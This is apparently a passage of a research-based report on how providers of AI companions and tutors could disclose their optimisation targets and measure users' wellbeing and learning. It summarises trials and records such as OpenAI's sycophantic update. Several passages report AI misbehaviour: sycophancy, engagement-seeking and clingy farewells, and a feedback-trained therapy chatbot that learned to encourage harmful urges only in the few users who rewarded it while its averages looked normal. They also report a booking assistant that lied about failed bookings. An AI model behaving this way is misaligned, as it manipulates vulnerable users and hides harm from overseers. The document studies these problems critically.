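Three days later OpenAI gave a fuller account. Several changes, including the new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had each looked beneficial alone, but the company believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the favourable A/B test. OpenAI's researchers were already studying emotional reliance, but its release checks included no test for sycophancy.

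*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI picked that model. The New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers created many versions, kept a handful with the best intelligence and safety scores, and A/B tested those. According to four employees, users preferred the replies of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

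OpenAI did not mention in its own account that HH had done well on daily return visits. Someone who read only the training records would have found the thumbs-up signal but missed the return visits. Neither account shows how much weight OpenAI gave the return figures relative to users' ratings, so notes of the decision would be more useful here than another description of the training.

OpenAI's rollback was also a selection. The company returned to its late-March version, which was also among the updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called too sycophantic. It didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. Users got the flattery along with those gains, and a record of why OpenAI chose the March version might not mention flattery.

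### Prompts, features and targets

Changes to a system prompt seldom come with a stated objective. A tutor's prompt might include "End each reply with a question" to make students think, or because that instruction produced the longest sessions in a test. The wording is the same either way. Old versions of the prompt help only if the people who edited it also recorded why they made each change and what they measured afterwards. The same is true of notification rules.

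People preparing a disclosure may also overlook features that have little to do with a reply's wording. Irvine and colleagues found that adding a one-second delay shortened conversations by about 3%. At Meta, how regularly people used the characters rose by 2.1%, mainly because the characters could send pictures without being asked. A provider could raise engagement by adjusting either feature without changing its model.

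Business targets change faster than training methods. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. An accurate disclosure from September could have been out of date by November, so each answer in a disclosure needs a date.

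### Why insiders can still get the answer wrong

Teams inside a company can have different objectives. OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users. If asked what ChatGPT was optimised for, that team would have given a sincere answer that didn't describe the release. It is therefore useful to record who prevails when teams disagree. OpenAI has since committed to treating behaviour problems, including problems with personality, as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests look good. A provider could publish a rule like this for settling conflicts and keep a list of the launches blocked under it.

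When a provider licenses its model from another company, each company holds different records. In 2020 the companion app Replika used a language model from OpenAI. OpenAI had trained the model, but not to provide therapy, and some users relied on their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. Replika adapted the model to act as a friend and later began charging for erotic messages. Neither company alone could have supplied every record in the table. A provider in Replika's position should name its supplier and say which questions the supplier hasn't answered. It could also write those questions into its next contract.

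Training data can carry an objective from one system into another. Chai's researchers chose a chatbot fine-tuned on novels because training on ordinary conversations had produced bland replies. That chatbot could have learned clingy farewells from fiction without any reward for longer sessions. Meta also fed conversations with released models back into training. If a company has picked each release for engagement, the conversations it collects come disproportionately from people who stayed, so engagement would still influence the next training run even if the company removed the engagement signal from it.

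Some inherited behaviour is hard to trace even with every record available. Meta's engineers tried to stop a model from using more emojis by deleting all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training because the model copied and amplified the style of earlier messages in the conversation, so examining the reward would not have revealed the cause.

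Optimisation can also produce the opposite of what people expect. The Meta model with the highest weight on heart reactions from users said "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, compared with 0.72% for the version with no weight on them, and sometimes tried to end conversations for no reason. Users often give a heart when they are leaving, so the model learned to say goodbye. The team had picked hearts partly because they predicted retention, and a critic who knew this would probably have expected the model to try to keep users from leaving.

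The most worrying unintended effects may involve only a few users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on ratings from simulated users played by other language models. In one set of conversations, users told a therapy chatbot about harmful urges, such as a wish to use drugs. When just 2% of these users would reward encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage those users while behaving properly with everyone else.

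The researchers tried to prevent such behaviour by using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This helped in some cases, but a booking assistant that stopped lying about failed bookings began talking users out of booking. Experiments with simulated users can't show how often this happens in real products, but these do show that an average can hide it. The therapy chatbot for which such users made up 2% of training users scored about the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. A provider that kept only average ratings and scores could answer every question about its objectives honestly without knowing it had trained a model like that.

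## Measuring whether a companion is good for its users

A provider can measure engagement by counting heart reactions and return visits, but to say that it optimises a companion for wellbeing, it has to ask users how they are. It also has to decide which outcome to ask about, how long to wait before asking, which users to ask and what to compare their answers with, and each decision can change the result. Researchers who made different decisions have found that companions relieve loneliness, worsen it or make no difference, and more than one of these findings can be true.

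### How people feel after a conversation

The clearest evidence of benefit comes from asking people how lonely they feel just before and after they use a chatbot. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) describes a week-long experiment in which the average loneliness score was 36.6 before a session and about 7.6 points lower afterwards. Participants had expected the chatbot to help less than it did. Loneliness also declined over the week in the comparison group, perhaps because the daily check-ins felt caring. A provider that surveyed only its own users would have attributed all of their improvement to the companion.

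Interviews give a better idea of what the relief consists of. Most of the young adults in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), who had romantic relationships with AI companions, felt that their companions understood and supported them. Some relied on a companion between therapy sessions, including a man who wanted someone to listen rather than give advice. Another man managed stress better with his companion's help, then stopped both his anxiety medication and his therapy. He may have recovered or made a dangerous decision, and a survey asking whether the companion had helped would record a yes in either case.

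The benefit also depends on whether someone wanted to talk to an AI. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. Only those who had preferred the AI rated its support above a human's. Most people who download a companion app have chosen to talk to an AI, so their ratings may be accurate without applying to someone who turns to a chatbot because no person is available.

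### Trials that last for weeks

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether the good feeling lasts. They found a direction in a language model's internal activity that affected how much it behaved as if it wanted a relationship with the user. By adding or subtracting different amounts of it, they produced five versions of the model, the least relationship-seeking of which was cold and formal, while the most relationship-seeking expressed emotions and claimed to have lived experiences. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

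People's mood improved more after talking to the relationship-seeking versions than to the colder ones, by about 2.5 points on a 100-point scale, but this advantage shrank over the month. People also found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging, but that lead fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. A provider that runs a short A/B test is therefore comparing versions when warmth appeals to users most.

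After four weeks, the warm versions had made no detectable difference to emotional or social health. Kirk and colleagues combined standard questionnaires into a score for emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) and one for social health (loneliness and social connection). The difference between warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10).

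Attachment did change, with users of the warm versions sadder when conversations ended (by 6 points out of 100) and more interested in having an AI companion in future (also by about 6 points). The researchers also found that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern that resembles the early stages of dependence. That figure includes people whose wanting rose and liking fell by any amount, so it isn't a rate of addiction. The comparison between groups is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. When the conversations were also about personal and emotional matters, it was about one more for every 11.

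The moderately warm version produced the most attachment and was also the most engaging. A provider that chose between versions based on engagement would tend to pick it, and wouldn't learn about its effect on attachment unless it measured that separately.

Everyone in this trial talked to an AI, so it can show whether warmth helps but not whether people would be better off without a chatbot. The largest trial that OpenAI has helped to run has the same limitation. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 981 people a chatbot for four weeks. They varied the chatbot's format (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and the type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Neither significantly affected loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

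People who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse on these measures. The researchers randomised the type of chatbot but not the amount of use, so this result doesn't show whether heavier use caused the worse outcomes. Someone may talk to a chatbot more because they are having a bad month. The finding is still a good reason to look at heavy users separately.

Shi and colleagues later used the same trial to examine whom people would prefer to talk to about personal issues. Daily conversations shifted that preference from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal. A provider that measured only loneliness would have reported no effect over the month and missed that some users had become less inclined to confide in people.

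### Compared with what?

Three randomised studies included people who weren't using a chatbot, and each compared chatbot use with something different. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, found no significant effect on people's social health or relationships after 21 days. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a research review, reports that the comparison group played word games and that the games were more habit-forming than the companion. With only 183 participants, the trial could easily have missed a small benefit or harm.

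The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports a trial in which 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI friend or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted each other became less lonely, by around nine percent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better than the journal. But first-semester students are surrounded by people who also want friends. A housebound widower may have no such person to text, so for him it is more useful to compare the chatbot with whatever he would otherwise do that evening.

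In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, one group for two weeks and the other for a single day, and blocked more than thirty such services. The two-week group saw more people in person and became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the other group, roughly enough to move a typical person from the 50th to the 46th percentile of loneliness. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, although only 442 people answered that survey.

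Mood and general wellbeing didn't change. Participants knew which group they were in, and the effect on loneliness was only modestly stronger than chance would produce. Most used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so the experiment provides little evidence about losing a companion. But some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked an AI, which suggests how any assistant might affect a person's social life.

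These results can be reconciled with the before-and-after studies, because a conversation with a companion can relieve loneliness for an hour even if a habit of such conversations replaces phone calls to friends. No trial has yet followed companion users long enough to show whether this usually happens.

"No significant effect" can mean that any effect is small or that the study was too imprecise to tell. Kirk and colleagues' narrow intervals rule out all but small average differences between warm and cold versions. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three trials with 190 participants and also found no significant effect on loneliness, but its interval ran from a reduction of 2.57 standard deviations to an increase of 1.23, so the agents could have greatly reduced loneliness or greatly increased it. A provider that reports finding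 no harm should have to publish the interval.

### Following users for a year

Studies of existing companion users last longer than the trials, but researchers can't control who uses a chatbot or how much. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to keep doing so. Those still heavily engaged a year later spent less time with other people in person, which was associated with lower wellbeing.

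The researchers estimated the size of this path by multiplying its two links. A user one standard deviation above average in intensity spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and each standard deviation of time with people went with about 0.14 more wellbeing:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

The effect would be small even if every step were causal. The study measured time with people only in the second survey, so causation may also run the other way. Someone whose friends moved away during the year might have turned to Character.AI afterwards. Nearly 63% of participants dropped out, and those with lower wellbeing at the start were more likely to return. The researchers adjusted for the differences they could observe, but unobserved ones may remain.

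Yutong Zhang, who led the study, compared AI companionship to a "social snack" in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, meaning that it eases loneliness without meeting the need for connection. The comparison fits the evidence on short-term relief, but her data don't show that using a companion displaces human relationships.

The choice of questionnaire can change which way the effect seems to run. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their use of social chatbots later became lonelier. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but using chatbots did not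 predict feeling less connected. A provider could truthfully report no sign of harm by choosing the second measure, while a critic could point to the first. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and advise against strong conclusions.

Some older people may do better with AI companions. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a study of 291 older adults living alone, in which loneliness fell over two months among frequent users of an AI smart speaker. Like the Character.AI users, they chose how often to use it, so it is again unclear whether use caused the change.

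### Lonely users and misleading averages

Lonely people seek companions out, which can make a helpful product look harmful. The review of attachment research mentions a study of students using chatbots built on GPT-3, about 90% of whom were lonely, far more than in comparable student populations. An invented town shows how much this matters. Half of its adults have a loneliness score of 60 and half have a score of 20. A companion lowers every user's score by 5, and 40% of the lonely half use it, compared with 10% of the others. The averages are then:

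users: (0.20 × 55 + 0.05 × 15) ÷ 0.25 = 47

everyone else: (0.30 × 60 + 0.45 × 20) ÷ 0.75 = 36

The companion has helped everyone who used it, yet its users are 11 points lonelier than their neighbours.

In the best-known survey of Character.AI, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) questioned 1,131 adult users, 237 of whom also donated their chat histories. Those who used the chatbots mainly for companionship had lower wellbeing, especially if they used them intensively or confided in them a great deal. They also tended to have fewer close friends and relatives. The survey took place at one point in time, so it can't show whether companionship use lowers wellbeing, low wellbeing leads to companionship use, or both. The researchers also looked for signs that companionship made up for having few close ties, and found none.

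In their data, the number of companion users also depends heavily on the definition. Only 11.8% of participants chose companionship as their main reason for using Character.AI, but 51% described their chatbots with words such as "friend" or "partner", and nearly 93% of those who donated chats had at least one companionship conversation. A provider that studied only the first group would miss most of the users it needed to study.

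In the questionnaires, people who used the chatbots more intensively tended to report higher wellbeing, and a provider would probably prefer to quote this finding. But the questionnaire measured things like taking pride in using the chatbots as well as time spent on them. The positive link disappeared in the analysis based on donated chats.

Closer relationships with AI don't always go with worse outcomes. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) sorted 467 people who used AI socially into five groups by how they related to it. The most closely bonded group was the least lonely, averaging 2.63 on a seven-point loneliness scale, compared with 4.05 in the most detached group. People in the bonded group didn't generally believe that the AI had feelings, and they valued its usefulness as well as its company. But the group contained only about 30 people, and a survey of current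 users misses people who quit after a bad experience.

Here too, another measure would have given a provider a more impressive result, because people can be happy with a companion and remain about as lonely as before. Group membership explained 34% of the variation in how far people felt that interacting with the AI met their need for closeness and care, but only 4% of the variation in loneliness.

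Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular companion users and likewise found several types of user with different outcomes. The amount of use did not directly predict loneliness, but neuroticism, social network size and problematic use did. If these types of user respond differently to the same product, the average effect may not describe any of them. For example, if a companion made nine of every ten users one point less lonely and the tenth nine points lonelier, its average effect would be zero.

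The most serious gap in this research concerns teenagers. Kirk and colleagues, Folk and Dunn, Sahandi and Banks, and both studies of Character.AI recruited only adults. A provider with many 15-year-old users can't assume these results apply to them.

### What a provider could say on this evidence

Each kind of study supports some sentences in a disclosure and not others. The sentences in this table are invented.

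| Evidence | What the provider could say | What it could not say |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews or a survey of current users | "Most users we asked say they feel better" | That the companion is the reason, or that people who left agree |
| Ratings before and after each session | "Users feel less lonely straight after a conversation" | That they are less lonely a month later |
| A survey compared with usage logs | "Heavy users report lower wellbeing than light users" | That heavy use lowers wellbeing |
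| The same users followed for a year | "People who used it more saw friends less a year later" | That they would have seen friends more without it |
| A four-week trial of two versions | "The warmer version made users no less lonely than the plainer one" | That either is better than no companion |
| A six-month trial against no companion | "Use causes less loneliness after six months" | That this holds for other kinds of users, or for later versions |

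None of the trials described above would support the last claim, because the longest ran for four weeks. An open-ended companion would need its own evidence for the claim, though providers may want to cite research on therapy chatbots, which deliver structured exercises. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review, considers the evidence for short-term relief of symptoms stronger for therapy chatbots than for open-ended companions, but specific to therapy chatbots.

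A provider could run the six-month trial without forbidding anyone to use its product, by randomising an invitation. Suppose it offers free subscriptions to a random half of the people on a waiting list. After six months, 60% of those invited and 10% of the rest have used the companion, and the invited half is on average 1 point less lonely. The invitation changed whether half of the people used it, so the estimated effect on those people is:

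1 ÷ (0.60 − 0.10) = 2 points

The provider has to count everyone it invited, including people who gave up after a day, and the invitation itself must not cheer people up.

The main obstacle is the number of people needed. A rule of thumb is that a simple trial needs about 16 ÷ d² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations. For a difference of 0.1, similar to the one Zhao and colleagues found, that is 1,600 people per group, although surveying the same people repeatedly can reduce the number. If an invitation changes the behaviour of only half of those who get it, the measured difference between the groups falls to 0.05 and the number needed rises to 6,400 per group. A large provider could easily recruit that many, but a start-up couldn't and should make a more modest claim.

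### A minimum set of measures

A provider that wants to use the word "wellbeing" in a disclosure should measure at least five things:

- Loneliness, using a scale with several questions. Folk and Dunn's results show how far a conclusion can depend on a single question.
- Depression, anxiety and general wellbeing. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment loneliness fell while mood stayed the same, so neither can stand in for the other.
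- Time spent with other people in person, from the start. This is the most plausible route by which a pleasant companion could do harm, and a provider that measures it only at the end can't tell which change came first.
- Dependence, including distress when the companion is unavailable and whether people want it more while enjoying it less. In engagement figures, a dependent user looks like a satisfied one.
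- Actual use, taken from logs and divided by type of conversation. People's descriptions of their own use can give a different picture, and personal conversations seem to have different effects from other kinds.

The first two needn't be a burden, since the four questionnaires Kirk and colleagues used to measure loneliness, social connection, mood and general wellbeing have 23 questions in total.

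The provider should survey users before they start, after one month and after six months. A month is long enough for some of the early appeal to fade. Users' views of a chatbot can also take weeks to develop. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 companion users talked to an unfamiliar chatbot once a week, and their views of it started to resemble their views of their own companions only in the third week. Six months gives changes in friendships and habits more time to appear. Both follow-ups should include people who have stopped using the companion, since some may have been harmed by it and others may no longer need it.

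The provider should name its main measure and its comparison group before it sees any results. A study with five measures, two follow-up dates and six groups of users makes 60 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about three of them would look statistically significant by chance even if the companion did nothing. Alongside each average, the provider should publish the proportion of users whose wellbeing clearly declined, with separate figures for people who were lonely at the start, heavy users and minors.

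Surveys won't detect the rarest and worst outcomes. If a companion contributed to a suicide attempt by one user in 10,000, a trial in which 2,000 people used it would have only an 18% chance of including one such case. Providers need to count and investigate serious incidents separately, however good their average results look.

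## Measuring whether a tutor teaches, and what schools should ask

Learning is easier to measure than wellbeing because a tutor's provider can test students on what they have learned. But students have to take the test without the tutor. If a student gets 18 of 20 practice questions right with an AI's help, that score doesn't show how many the student could answer alone, as most exams require.

Tutors also need separate treatment because good teaching can be annoying. Learning often means struggling with a problem, getting a hint when you wanted the answer, and stopping once the work makes sense. Satisfaction ratings favour a tutor that makes homework quick, and usage figures favour one that students open often and keep talking to. A provider that used either measure to choose between versions could easily pick the one that teaches less.

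### Scores with the tool and without it

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports the best-known experiment on whether AI tutors teach. It involved nearly a thousand students at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. About fifty classes each had four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, the students practised, and then they sat a closed-book exam with problems closely resembling the practice ones.

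The researchers varied only what classes could use during practice. Some had only their notes and textbook. Others also had either a plain chat interface to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, or a guarded version. The guarded version's prompt contained the solution to each problem, a list of common mistakes, and instructions to give hints but never the full solution.

The paper reports that practice scores were 48% higher with the plain version and 127% higher with the guarded one, and that exam scores were 17% lower with the plain version. Those are percentages of the textbook group's average scores, which appear in the working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. With scores running from 0 to 1, the arithmetic holds up:

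plain version, practice: 0.137 ÷ 0.284 = 48%

guarded version, practice: 0.361 ÷ 0.284 = 127%

plain version, exam: −0.054 ÷ 0.321 = −17%

Adding each effect to the textbook group's average gives scores out of 100, shown here with the other things the researchers measured.

| | Textbook only | Plain GPT-4 | Guarded GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice score | 28.4 | 42.1 | 64.5 |
| Exam score, without AI | 32.1 | 26.7 | 31.7 |
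| Messages per problem | None | Fewer | More, and rising over the four sessions |
| Time with the AI | None | Less | 13% more than with the plain version |
| Students' view of their exam performance | Used as the comparison | No worse | Better |

The plain version lowered students' exam scores by about 5 points out of 100, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 10. The guarded version's effect was close to zero (between about 3 points worse and 2 points better). It avoided most of the harm, but there is no sign that it taught more than the textbook. Each exam came straight after the practice, so these results don't show what a year with either tutor would do.

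The guarded version would look excellent on an engagement dashboard, with many messages, long sessions and more than double the practice score, and the plain version would look moderately successful. The textbook group, which did at least as well as either in the exam, wouldn't appear. A student survey wouldn't have revealed this, since students with the plain version didn't notice that they had learned less. Engagement did rank the two AI versions correctly, because students had to work for an answer from the guarded one, so a provider can't offer short sessions as proof that its tutor teaches.

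Copying most likely caused the damage. Students' most common message to the plain version was "What is the answer?", and when the researchers repeatedly asked it that question, GPT-4 was right only 51% of the time. Its logical errors lowered students' practice scores but had no detectable effect on their results on the matching exam problems, which suggests that students copied the mistakes without absorbing them. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, which would raise practice scores further without giving students any more reason to think through the problems.

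The plain version's prompt also told GPT-4 that its goal was to tutor a student through the problem and that it should follow the student's instructions carefully. A provider could truthfully say "we instruct our AI to act as a tutor" about this version, even though it lowered exam scores.

### Trials with better results

Most later trials have had more favourable results for AI. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) pooled 14 randomised studies, including the Turkish one, that compared students with and without AI and then tested both groups unaided. The average gain was 0.19 standard deviations (95% interval 0.08 to 0.29), enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

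In one experiment, 211 undergraduates had 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and a randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT or any other AI. A week later, that group scored 3.9 percentage points higher on a test taken without AI. Graders rated the essays of students who had ChatGPT write for them 1.5 standard deviations above those of the no-AI group, but the essays these students wrote unaided a week later were no better than anyone else's. Students who asked ChatGPT for explanations kept a modest lead on the test.

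Only 9% of the AI users, perhaps seven people, relied on it purely to write, and they chose to use it that way. Contractor and Reyes found firmer evidence in six experiments that randomly assigned learners to be steered towards different ways of using the same tool. Steering them towards doing more of the thinking themselves raised later test scores in four of the six.

In *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), 2,383 adults spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with an expert human tutor, or watching unrelated videos. Before and immediately after, they took tests with questions like those in the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam. The AI groups improved by about 6 percentage points more than the video group, or 1.5 to 2 extra correct answers out of 27. Their overall gains were statistically equivalent to those from human tutoring, although equivalence wasn't established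 for the verbal section alone. No group spent the hour practising alone, so the trial can't separate the value of the tutor from the value of the practice questions. The Turkish experiment could, and it detected no added benefit from the guarded tutor.

In the maths sessions, students who sent more messages got more practice problems right, and those students gained more. There was no significant link in the verbal sessions. Since every session lasted an hour, more messages meant a busier hour, not a longer one. On an app that students can keep open all evening, more messages could mean busier use or longer use. Less time isn't reliably a good sign. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), an analysis of records from the maths platform ALEKS, concluded that generative AI had reduced both study time and the knowledge students built. Four of its authors work for the company that owns ALEKS.

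*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools, in which good teaching conflicted with pupils' patience. LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, drafted messages that human tutors could edit before sending. Pupils who got this help answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for pupils who had human tutors alone. The interval for that difference ran from 1.4 percentage points worse to 12.4 points better.

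The tutors changed about a quarter of the drafts, most often to keep the questions from frustrating pupils. One tutor described a pupil who already had the right answer, was asked to dig deeper, and asked if he could leave. Sometimes a pupil is right to want to stop, but a provider that trained its AI tutor on pupils' ratings would tend to remove the useful questions along with the tiresome ones.

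Some of the value may lie outside the conversation. In a trial that its researchers discussed with Knowledge at Wharton, every student had the same AI tutor, but the software personalised the practice problems for only some of them. Those students scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on the final exam than the others.

### What providers say their learning modes are for

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Khan Academy all describe their learning tools as guiding students instead of handing them answers. They have published very different amounts of evidence that students learn more as a result.

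According to OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026), ChatGPT's study mode follows instructions intended to support "true learning, not just answers". OpenAI tested it on more than 300 college students preparing for exams. Students with access to study mode scored roughly 15% higher in microeconomics than those who used web search and YouTube, but there was no clear difference in neuroscience. Exam scores are the right sort of measure for the stated goal. But the comparison group had no AI, so the trial can't show that study mode teaches better than ordinary ChatGPT, which many students would otherwise use.

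OpenAI is now validating a broader set of measures, including persistence and motivation, with nearly 20,000 students in Estonia. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* raises concerns about a company inventing its own measures. Those concerns are fair for the parts that use software to grade conversations, but less so for the standard tests and school exam results that OpenAI also plans to use. Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026) noted in March that no long-term results had been published.

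Not all of OpenAI's other studies measure learning. *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) reports that ChatGPT improved the quality of students' work on an assignment, which is a measure of how they perform with the tool. OpenAI also said in *Introducing study mode* that it was exploring ways to make study mode "more engaging and helpful", such as progress tracking. A school could ask whether OpenAI will use return visits or exam results to decide whether to keep such a feature.

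Google's evidence fits its stated aim most closely. Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, writes that the company tuned Gemini's Guided Learning to build understanding before giving direct answers. Over eight weeks in 12 schools, classes that used it gained 0.258 standard deviations more in maths than classes with normal lessons, on a test students took unaided. Teachers planned the lessons and led the discussions, so the gain reflects the whole programme, not just the software. Students already stronger at maths gained most. Ghahramani also treats high usage as a sign that students enjoyed class more, but their teachers had scheduled much of that use.

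Khan Academy's tutor, Khanmigo, had a longer and more independent test in *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, with Khanmigo set to coach pupils through problems. Pupils assigned to Khan Academy with Khanmigo gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about the same as earlier research had found for Khan Academy practice without AI. LA School Report says pupils consulted Khanmigo on only a third of the days they practised and after 17% of their mistakes. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, called Khanmigo's release a "non-event" for students.

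In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan prefers a figure of 0.14 standard deviations, the estimated effect of a full year of active participation. Both figures can be right, but a school that buys the product for everyone should expect the smaller one unless its pupils practise more than those in the Tennessee schools did.

The trial also shows that a provider can have a good reason to want more use, because a tutor can't teach pupils who ignore it. But how pupils use the tutor also matters. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) found their most encouraging results when AI help was part of exercises that pupils had to master, but even those gains were only marginally significant on a later test.

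The Decoder reports that Learning Mode in Anthropic's Claude asks guiding questions and encourages reflection, but none of the trials above tested whether students learn more from it.

### England's product standards

England's Department for Education has detailed safety standards for these products, *Generative AI*, which it updated on 19 January 2026. They are guidance for suppliers, but schools can also use them when choosing tools. Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, notes that the update added sections on cognitive development and manipulation, and suspects that many tools in schools don't yet comply.

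On cognitive development, the department expects products for pupils to:

- begin with hints or partial steps, and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt
- make it harder, or require a teacher's approval, to switch from coaching to a mode that gives answers more freely
- detect when pupils get the system to do their thinking, and report this to teachers

Suppliers should also publish a child-development impact plan that names the outcomes they will measure.

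The section on manipulation rules out flattery, guilt or fear as motivation, and "designing interactions to prolong use, for increased engagement or revenue". Elsewhere the standards call for default time limits that pupils can't bypass. Under the standards, suppliers also shouldn't change how a product responds when a pupil tries to leave, which would cover companion apps' emotional appeals to stay when a user says goodbye.

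The standards allow persistent questioning if it has a clear teaching purpose. Since a tutor's questions look the same whatever their purpose, a school has to ask the provider how it chose the questions.

The rules about hints describe a tutor much like the guarded GPT-4 in Turkey, which protected students from harm but didn't raise their exam scores. A product could follow all of them and teach no more than a textbook. The rules may also be stricter than some students need, since the undergraduates in Contractor and Reyes's experiment learned from asking an ordinary chatbot to explain things. The standards require "robust and transparent evidence" for a supplier's claims, but they let the supplier choose which outcome to measure.

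### Questions to ask before buying

Oak National Academy, which makes an AI lesson assistant for teachers, suggests drawing questions from the standards. The questions below focus on learning and on the provider's targets. The answers are invented.

| Question | Adequate answer | Inadequate answer |
|---|---|---|
| What outcome did you measure? | "Scores on a fractions test that outside teachers wrote" | "Pupils solved twice as many practice problems" |
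| Did pupils have the tool during the test? | "No. They took it on paper after the unit, and a similar one six weeks later" | "The test is in the app, so help is always available" |
| What did the comparison group do? | "The same exercises for the same time, without the AI" | "We compared pupils' scores before and after" |
| Who ran the study? | "A university. We paid, but had no say over publication, and here is the full paper" | "Our research team. We can send you a summary" |
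| Which pupils took part? | "Year 8 in twelve state schools, with separate results for the weakest third" | "Learners of all ages around the world" |
| Whom did you count? | "Everyone we assigned to the tool, including those who hardly opened it" | "Pupils who used it for at least 30 minutes a week" |
| Is it the version we would get? | "The same settings but a newer model, which we are retesting this term" | "Ours has improved a lot since then" |
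| What usage targets does the product team have? | "That pupils finish the work their teacher sets. We have no targets for daily users or session length" | "We care about learning, not engagement" |
| What if pupils prefer a version that teaches less? | "We don't release it. We dropped one in March, and can show you the results" | "Pupils like our tutor because it works" |

Companies can make claims that sound scientific but don't answer the first few questions. SchoolAI, which sells an AI platform to schools, advertises "28% greater critical thinking" after analysing 13,882 conversations between pupils and its software from October 2023 and October 2025. The figure describes what pupils typed while using the product. Over those two years, the software may have become better at drawing out longer answers, and different pupils may have been using it. A head teacher should ask how the same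 pupils did on a piece of reasoning they wrote alone.

The answer about usage targets needs the most careful reading. "None" would be a surprising answer from any company, and possibly a bad one, given how little the Tennessee pupils used Khanmigo. Google's trial in Sierra Leone had a target of 12 hours over eight weeks, which gave teachers a definite amount to plan for. A target set by the work, such as finishing an assignment, is easy to defend, but one that rises every quarter gives the product team a reason to keep pupils on the app after they have finished. The school should ask to see the target in writing and find out whether anyone's bonus depends on it.

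A young company may have to answer several of these questions with "we haven't measured that yet". That is a better answer than a practice score presented as evidence of learning, and a school could still try the product on a short contract that requires a proper test.

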